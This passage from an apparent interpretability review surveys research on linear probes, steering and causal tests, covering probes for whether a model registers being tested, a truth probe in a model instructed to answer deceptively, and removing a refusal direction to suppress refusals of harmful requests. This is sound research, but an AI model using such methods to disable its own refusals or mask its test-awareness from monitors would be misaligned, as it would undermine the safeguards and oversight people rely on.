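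A more realistic version of the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt stated her view more emphatically. This is a small-scale case of the human simulator in ARC's thought experiment, since a probe meant to detect truth had learned what somebody believes.

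*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the problem in terms of prominence. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. On the prompts that Burns and colleagues used, truth was often prominent enough for CCS to find, which anyone could confirm by checking the answers. But CCS was meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and for those questions a user could not tell a truth direction from an Alice direction.

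### How much depends on the wording

Many researchers find a direction more simply, using the difference of averages common in steering, but they still have to choose the prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much that choice matters for directions meant to detect whether a model registers a prompt as a test.

Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Each pair gave one direction for each model. Noël scored each direction by how far its AUC was from 0.5 at the best layer, on a fixed set of 400 prompts.

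Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. The two pairs used the same description of the test and differed only in how they described ordinary use. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher or lower, and both results fall within Noël's range.

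The wording was producing the trends. With only four models, a mix of positive and negative trends could easily arise by chance, but when Noël recomputed each trend on separate halves of the scoring prompts, the two halves agreed closely. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Directions built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Even a direction designed to carry no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the two groups of scoring prompts differ in surface form.

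Noël estimates that using more wordings would make such comparisons more reliable, while using more scoring prompts would barely help. This finding is about the measuring method and does not show whether models represent being tested.

### Readable without being used

A probe that passes all these checks may still read something the model doesn't use. Testing this requires changing the internal state and measuring the effect. A large enough change in any direction will have some effect, so the usual comparison is a change of the same size in a random direction, applied at the same place.

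*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) makes this comparison on a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. The network is not a language model, but all its reasoning happens in activations. Linear probes were about 90% accurate at reading facts such as whether a Sudoku grid breaks a rule. Removing the probes' directions harmed the network's performance no more than removing random ones.

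The network needed the state that these probes read, since setting it to zero at every step cut the share of correct Sudoku cells by about 19 percentage points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the activation space. If so, other directions may carry the same information as the one removed, and the network may use that information even though the ablation failed.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked the gap between what probes can read from a model's internal states and what those states cause the model to do over the course of training. It tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes already read the target with an AUC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The models' logit margins took much longer to become informative. In the largest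 model, their AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 during training.

Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, this moved the logit margin no more than random directions did. In four of the other five, it moved the margin the wrong way, and the one helpful effect was gone by the next checkpoint. Adding more of the direction made no difference. These directions were still not reliably causal at the end of training, although the paper's subtitle describes representations as becoming readable "before they become causal".

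The negative result is weakest for the biggest models, because measurement noise at 6.9 and 12 billion parameters was about 0.03 units of logit margin, larger than any effect in the study. The AUC was also almost perfect after less than 1% of training, which suggests that the target was easy to read from the prompts themselves. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models, from another developer, showed the same pattern more weakly.

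Ravulapalli and Chadha similarly found that probes became better over the training of Pythia-1.4B at reading which task went with which name, but they detected no trend in how well this information lined up with the directions that most affect the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses the word "epiphenomenal" for information that is readable but has no causal connection to the output.

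A probe's direction can also mix components that the model uses with components that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features by how well they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

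Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so removing the features had not simply broken it.

The contrast shrank when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features changed 12% of answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random features 1%. Probe-only features therefore clearly affect the model's answers, and the paper's title overstates its result. The results still show that one cannot tell from the probe's weights alone which of its features matter most to the model.

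### Effective without being readable

An internal state can also affect a model's output even when a reading method fails to decode it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf built each vector by averaging the activations on prompts that contained worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracting the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf expected steering with these vectors to fail wherever the logit lens could not find the answer.

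The study tested six models on twelve tasks, for 72 cases. Steering counted as successful if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and the logit lens counted as successful if its top ten tokens included the right answer more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 cases, steering alone in ten, and the lens alone in three. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at an early layer produced the right capital 88% of the time. Without the vector, the lens's top ten tokens included the right capital at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

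Nadaf then trained a small neural network as a more powerful probe, and it recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the other five, steering worked even though every decoder had failed.

These five cases have plausible explanations. The decoders searched for the answer in the activations of unsteered prompts, but the vector probably supplies an instruction for later layers to carry out, not the answer itself. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the vectors, the top tokens were mostly gibberish. Three of the five cases also concern the colours of objects. The probe had the right colour in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but there are so few colours to guess that a control probe trained on shuffled answers did at least as well. This left the probe little room to beat the control, so the study found no good evidence that the colour was readable, but it did not show that the colour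 was absent.

### The refusal direction

What can be read from a model's internal state matches what causes its behavior much better for refusal. Chat models decline requests they have been trained to treat as harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal state behind these refusals in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless requests.

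When Arditi and colleagues added this direction to the activations on harmless requests, the models refused those too. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. The first result shows that the direction is enough to produce a refusal, and the second shows that refusal normally depends on it. They had also chosen the direction by its effect on the models' behavior, whereas a probe's direction is chosen by how well it classifies.

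Later studies confirmed the effect with stricter controls. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how alarming words shift the activations of eight newer models and derived a related direction from that shift. Adding 1.5 times the average shift raised refusal rates by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding half as much had a smaller effect, and adding random directions of equal size changed refusal rates by at most 2 points.

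More than one direction controls refusal, contrary to the earlier claim. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for other directions and found whole cones of them. Each cone is built from a few basis directions, and every positive combination of these controls refusal. They also found that two directions at right angles need not work independently. The later layers are nonlinear, so intervening on one direction can change how strongly the model represents the other.

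*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests. The directions for these kinds clearly differed, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmless requests rose along with the rest. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that directions for different types of refusal affected the reason the model gave. The size of the effect on refusal rates varied by model family and was largest in Llama.

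Representing a request as harmful is also distinct from refusing it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. A model's compliance therefore doesn't show that it failed to represent the harm.

### What interventions get wrong

Interventions can also mislead, for example when they push an activation outside its normal range. If its component along some direction usually lies between −2 and 2 and a researcher adds 10, the later layers receive an input unlike any they processed in training. Their response is therefore weak evidence of what they do with a value of 1.

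Buchan observed such a breakdown in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) while steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. At least 88% of replies were still valid answers at steering strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were at strength 4. Researchers therefore try several strengths and check that the output stays coherent.

An intervention can also have an effect mostly because of its size rather than its direction. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding a harmfulness direction at first reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's judgments, but it reversed none in a repeat that matched the intervention's size to that of random directions. The paper's causal claim rests only on a similar result for Qwen2.5-14B, in which 33% of judgments were reversed.

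A comparison with random directions can fail to detect a subtler error. Nadaf cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues in which steering worked through "dormant pathways", separate from where the model appears to store the information. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *c* and *d*. On ordinary prompts, *c* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while *d* is always 0. The later layers ignore *c* and respond only to *d*.

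A probe along the direction (1, 1) separates true from false perfectly because it picks up *c*. Steering along (1, 1) changes the output because it changes *d*. Removing the direction also has an effect, since it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which changes *d* as well. The direction passes all three tests although the model never uses *c*. Testing the coordinates separately would expose the mistake, because changing *c* does nothing to the output and *d* never varies on ordinary prompts.

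An intervention may also work but affect more than its intended target. To test this, Buchan had a simulated user argue both sides of each topic, such as that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Steering cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with well-established facts by 14%. The two kinds of agreement occupied largely different parts of the activation space, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both, so this intervention could not use that difference to target sycophancy alone.

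Removing the refusal direction also has side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction found with Arditi and colleagues' method lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation lowered it less, to 56.7.

### A ladder of evidence

Claims about internal states differ in how much testing they have withstood, and four levels are worth keeping apart:

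1. Decodable: a probe predicts the property on examples it was not trained on.
2. Decodable beyond controls: the probe also clearly outperforms a control task and a baseline that sees only the text, and it still works when the prompts are reworded.
3. Causally effective: changing the activation within its normal range changes the output as predicted, and by more than random changes of equal size.
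4. Specific: the change affects the behavior in question and leaves related behavior alone.

The level of evidence a claim needs depends on its purpose. A probe used as an alarm needs only the second level, because a reliable alarm is useful even if the model does not use the state that triggers it. Claiming that a model uses information it does not write down requires the third level. Identifying that information, rather than something correlated with it, requires the fourth.

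## Do models know facts that they fail to state?

When a language model answers a factual question wrongly, it may lack the fact, or it may know the fact and fail to state it. Because the answer looks the same in both cases, researchers need a definition of knowledge that applies to both the model's activations and its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a definition and used it to test three models.

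### Knowledge as ranking

The definition takes a question, some correct answers, some plausible wrong answers, and a score that rates each answer using information from the model. Knowledge, K, is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong answer, that the score puts in the right order:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is 1 when the score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and about 0.5 when it ranks them at random. K resembles an AUC computed within a single question.

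A model's K depends on the method used to score its answers. An external score can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if at least one internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "True". Their internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations as it processed the question and the proposed answer.

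One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B's scores for six candidate answers were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
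| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the share in which the correct answer scores higher. The model's probability of writing each answer put "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and put "Volvo Buses" last, so K was 3/8. Adjusting for length lowered K to 2/8. When the researchers asked the model to judge each answer, "Volvo Buses" scored higher than three wrong answers and tied with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure, and "Volvo" scored higher than two, so K was 5/8. The probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so K was 1.

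The probe's highest score was 0.465, so anyone who accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. This does not affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Correct answers that never appear

The full study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, and had another language model judge which were correct. They added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones that the model could answer.

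The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model on every subject. The average relative gap was 40%, which means the probe would order 70% of pairs correctly if the best external score ordered 50% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking a model to judge an answer always worked better than using its probability of writing that answer, and Llama's gap was small because it judged answers well.

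For 56% of questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when it was added to the candidates. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

These missing answers limit how much sampling can improve accuracy. Picking the sample that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's ordinary answers, to 23.7%. Adding the reference answers to the samples raised accuracy under the same rule to 32.0%.

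In these cases, the added answer was the only candidate the model had not generated. The probe seems unlikely to have picked it out for that reason, because all the probe's training examples, correct and incorrect, were the model's own answers. A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

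### A model that always answers YES

A probe can also outperform a model's written answers for a more ordinary reason. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the premises of a logical argument and a proposed conclusion, then asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not".

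The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for forms of argument it was not trained on. But the logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no probe or training, already had an AUC of 0.887, so the probe's result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears.

The model prints YES whenever the margin is above zero. Here every margin was positive, so it always printed YES, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one a margin of 2.5. The margins are in the right order, but the model prints YES both times. Subtracting 3 from each gives 0.4 and −0.5, which correctly yields YES for the valid conclusion and NO for the invalid one. This error is called a threshold offset, meaning that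 the model's scores rank the cases well but the cut-off between the two answers is in the wrong place.

Villuri and colleagues fitted the number to subtract on 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each form. The best value was about 2.93, and subtracting it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They got the same 81% without labelled examples by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

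Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to about 82%, and the average margin moved from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero. The margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the threshold and did little to improve the model's judgment of the arguments.

The offset also explained much of the variation between prompts. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The probe found less unstated knowledge in larger models. Its lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. It still found some in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged.

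The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 84.8%, below the smaller model's 93.2%, largely because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Classifying by its logit margin with a fitted threshold, instead of by its written replies, gave 94.2%.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's printed answers reveal nothing, comparing the probe with the logit margin can show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

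| Regime | Probe's AUC | Margin's AUC | What would recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | High | About 0.5 | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing at this stage, since no linear probe can find the answer |

"Concealed" here means only that a probe can detect something that the margin does not reflect, and it implies no intent. A later section covers the separate case of models trained to withhold a fact.

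On the logic task, the probe may have partly detected that false conclusions sound odd. When the researchers removed the premises, making it impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. For conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, and so used the same words as the valid version, a probe reached only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them. The overall score therefore reflects both plausibility and logic.

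A maze task removed plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must judge whether a statement about its final position is true. Each false statement gave the correct end point of a different path, so the statement alone gave no clue to its truth, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

The small model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This is the largest gap in the study, and it does not fit the paper's main finding that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits. The margin achieved 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing on the logic task, but only 43% on the short paths. When a model has only partly worked something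 out, its activations may contain substantially more information about the answer than its logit margin does.

Some failures do not fit any of the three regimes. When the arbitrary labels A and B replaced YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Reversing the margin's sign would correct this, but moving the threshold would not.

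For open-ended answers, probes also need to be compared with a classifier that uses only the visible text. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using ten text features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Wrong answers were often visibly unfinished, so a probe could predict correctness using only information that a reader could also get from the text.

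### Can an offset explain hidden factual knowledge?

A threshold offset cannot account for the gap in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how the scores rank the answers, and adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Subtracting 0.5 from all six "True" probabilities in the Volvo example would still give a K of 5/8.

An offset that differs between answers could change their order. For example, "BMW" may get a high score partly because it is a common name, whatever the question. The length adjustment deals with one such bias, but none of the three external scores corrects for how common an answer is.

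*Inside-Out* includes a score close to the logit-margin control. The probability a model gives to "True" when asked to judge each answer ranks the answers identically to the margin if "True" and "False" take nearly all the probability between them. The probe beat this score for all three models. For Llama, as for the larger Qwen models, asking the model to judge each answer recovered most of what the probe found, but Gemma's 57% gap is harder to dismiss.

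The main weakness of *Inside-Out* is that its definition requires the internal score to beat every external score, but the experiment tested only three. One it did not test is a classifier trained on the full list of output probabilities after the model reads the question and the proposed answer. That list nearly determines the final state, so such a classifier might match a probe on the last layer, though perhaps not one on a middle layer. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers and the external scores were not trained. The paper therefore gives good evidence of knowledge that the usual ways of reading a model's output miss, but its 40% figure may overstate how much knowledge better methods would miss.

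### Gaps measured without the margin

Other reports of models that know more than they state omit the comparison altogether. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models on 80 questions about cause and effect whose prompts contradict common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The right answer was the one the prompt supported. A linear probe recovered it at least 97% of the time in every model, while the models' own Yes or No was right between 35% and 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang concluded that the models represent the right answer but fall back on common sense when they reply.

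Ding and Zhang report how often the Yes/No answers were right, but not how well the underlying margin ranks the questions. Their data suggest that it might rank them well. Four of the nine instruction-trained models answered Yes to more than 92% of the questions, although the correct answer was Yes for only 47.5%. This behavior looks much like Qwen3-0.6B's on the logic task, and a model that nearly always answers Yes is not falling back on common sense. Ding and Zhang fitted a new threshold for one model, but dismissed the result as an artifact because the calibration data were perfectly separable. A pure threshold problem could also produce perfect separation.

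Ding and Zhang concede that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question, so the probe may have detected the format instead of the causal claim. Probes trained on one wording and tested on another were right only 67% of the time on average. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct causal direction 99% of the time when the options were two opposite arrows labelled A and B, compared with 26% for an ordinary Yes/No question. The correct option seems always to have been A, so the higher score could reflect a preference for A rather than an ability to express the answer in a suitable format.

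*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models, before they begin to reply, represent what a request requires. Each request had three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs some calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When asked to classify the requests in words, the same models scored 54% to 69%.

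This study also lacks a margin control, since it scores only the text of the models' replies. The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given four examples in the prompt. This difference matters because some labels follow a convention that a model might not know even if it understood the request perfectly. For example, a request to "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user obviously means to book one.

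Classifiers that read only the words of the requests reached 83% to 86%, so most of the probes' success did not depend on activations. The probes outperformed the text classifiers on requests with misleading wording, at 58% to 62% against 36% to 39%. This is some evidence that the activations encode what a request needs, but Choo and colleagues have not shown that the models are unable to express it.

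### Does a model know more about its own errors than others do?

Probes can often predict from a model's activations whether it will answer correctly, before it has written anything. If the model has privileged knowledge of its own correctness, its activations should predict that correctness better than the activations of another model reading the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

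Across all the questions, probes trained on another model's activations usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as probes trained on the model's own activations. For example, a probe trained on Gemma's activations could predict Llama's success with little or no loss of accuracy. Such probes may just be measuring how hard the question is, or how obscure its subject is.

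Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage of using a model's own activations. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that Gemma will fail is usually a sign that Llama will too. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations then did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew towards the end of the network. There was no advantage on mathematics problems, perhaps because the difficulty of a calculation depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has memorised.

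The factual advantage is real but small. In a version of the test that also included a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures for Gemma on one trivia dataset imply an AUC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own activations and 0.50 for the best alternative, both close to chance. The choice of questions also handicaps the outside probe, because when the two models disagree, any sign of the other model's own success points to the wrong answer. The result shows that activations contain some information specific to each model, but it rarely made a measurable difference over a normal mix of questions.

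### Recall as the bottleneck

A model may also fail to state a fact stored in its weights because the question does not trigger recall. A different prompt might then recover the fact without a probe.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storage from recall using only what models write. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as encoding a fact if it can supply the missing detail when given the original passage up to that point, or when asked a question in the same context. It counts as knowing the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, it might have to say where Oasis played their first show and, in the other direction, which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A model passes each test if more than half of its gradable attempts are correct.

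The study covered 13 models. The best, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered directly. Scaling mainly increased the share of facts that models encoded. In the Gemma 3 family, the share not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

Models had much more trouble recalling obscure facts than storing them. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the passage gave the fact, but the gap disappeared when they could choose from a list of answers. As in *Inside-Out*, they could recognise the answer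 without being able to produce it.

The definitions make the gap between encoding and knowing look larger, because encoding requires only one success in two tests while knowing requires four out of four. The original passage may also contain clues that help a model infer the missing detail, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Even so, Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler account of some hidden knowledge, in which the right context would bring out in text facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals.

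Letting the best models write out their reasoning first cut their failures of recall to between 11% and 12%. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not state directly, and far fewer of those they did not encode. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped them retrieve facts they already had.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when there are no steps to work out, as with the date of an award. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of questions, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. It measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that the models rarely or never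 gave without it, even when sampled repeatedly.

Researchers found two reasons why reasoning makes Gemini-2.5-Flash more accurate, one of which is the extra computation. To test its effect alone, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching to reasoning mode. On the first set, performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

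Filler text never helped as much as real reasoning, and the rest of reasoning's benefit came largely from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again answered Birendra. When they instead supplied meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

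The same process can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because it may recall false facts along the way. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared several attempts at the same question.

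### Supplying the first token

A much smaller hint than a page of reasoning can also lead a model to the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to questions they had answered wrongly, then let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

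This study used no probe, so it offers no comparison between a probe and the logit margin, but the researchers checked the models' output probabilities. In about two-fifths of the errors by the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, the start of a correct answer was among the likely first tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Someone who could see those probabilities would have found the correct start among the candidates but would not have known which one to choose.

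For the remaining errors, the hint may have given the answer away. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris after seeing the letter P. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer and swapped the first tokens of their answers, so that each question received one correct and one incorrect start. They compared pairs in which the model had assigned the two starts about equal probability. If the hint only helped the model guess, the model should have continued both starts with the same confidence. Instead, the four models they tested continued the correct start more confidently for 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

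This preference is modest and of little use to someone who does not already have the answer. When the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it was most confident about, accuracy barely improved, because the model was usually even more confident in its original wrong answer.

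## Do models reason and plan in steps they never write?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it picked a rhyme first and then wrote a line that led up to it: "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues, in the 2025 study that also traced the Dallas prompt, found features for "rabbit" already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

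The model eventually writes the rhyme word, but it never writes "Texas" in the Dallas example. In both cases, it relied on something it had not yet written. Because tracing features takes a lot of work and often fails, the 2025 work could not establish how common such steps are. In Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used a tool that takes less work, the J-lens, to find unwritten steps and then change them. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

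### How the J-lens works

Suppose a researcher nudges an activation *h* at layer ℓ by a small amount *δ*. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last-layer vector, both at the same position and at later ones. For a small enough nudge the shift is close to *Mδ*. Here *M* is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each number in the last-layer vector changes with each number in *h*. *M* differs from prompt to prompt, because the same activation can do different things in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

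J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all prompts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

They then let this one matrix stand in for every layer after ℓ:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

W is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Averaging across prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in a single prompt. Suppose that in one prompt the score of "spider" rises by 2 for each unit of the activation's first coordinate and by 1 for each unit of the second. In another prompt, it again rises by 2 for each unit of the first but falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The average effect is 2 for the first coordinate, which has the same effect in both prompts, and 0 for the second, whose effects cancel.

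Each token has a direction of this kind at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains why the averaged direction is also the best one for steering. Averaging is linear, so the average effect of a small step equals its effect under the average matrix. A small step along the token's direction therefore raises the token's score more, on average over contexts, than any other step of the same length.

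The J-lens is worse at predicting the next token than either the logit lens or the tuned lens, a variant trained to match the model's final output, but this is an advantage for finding intermediate steps. On a prompt that the model answered with "red" after working out "Mars" as an intermediate step, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from early on, without the steps before it. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but gave meaningless fragments at earlier layers.

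Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, explains the difference intuitively. A trained predictor learns that a model with Mars in its activations will probably get to "red", so it outputs results the model has not yet computed. A tiny change to the activation is too small to trigger that later computation, so the effect of the change reflects what the activation represents now.

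### From spider to ant

To test whether the model uses the words that the J-lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the activation. Let *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ be the J-lens directions for the original word and its replacement. The researchers found the amounts *c*ₛ and *c*ₜ for which *c*ₛ*v*ₛ + *c*ₜ*v*ₜ comes closest to the activation, then traded the two amounts:

h′ = h + (cₜ − cₛ)vₛ + (cₛ − cₜ)vₜ

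If the two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5). The third coordinate does not change, and neither does any other component at right angles to the two directions.

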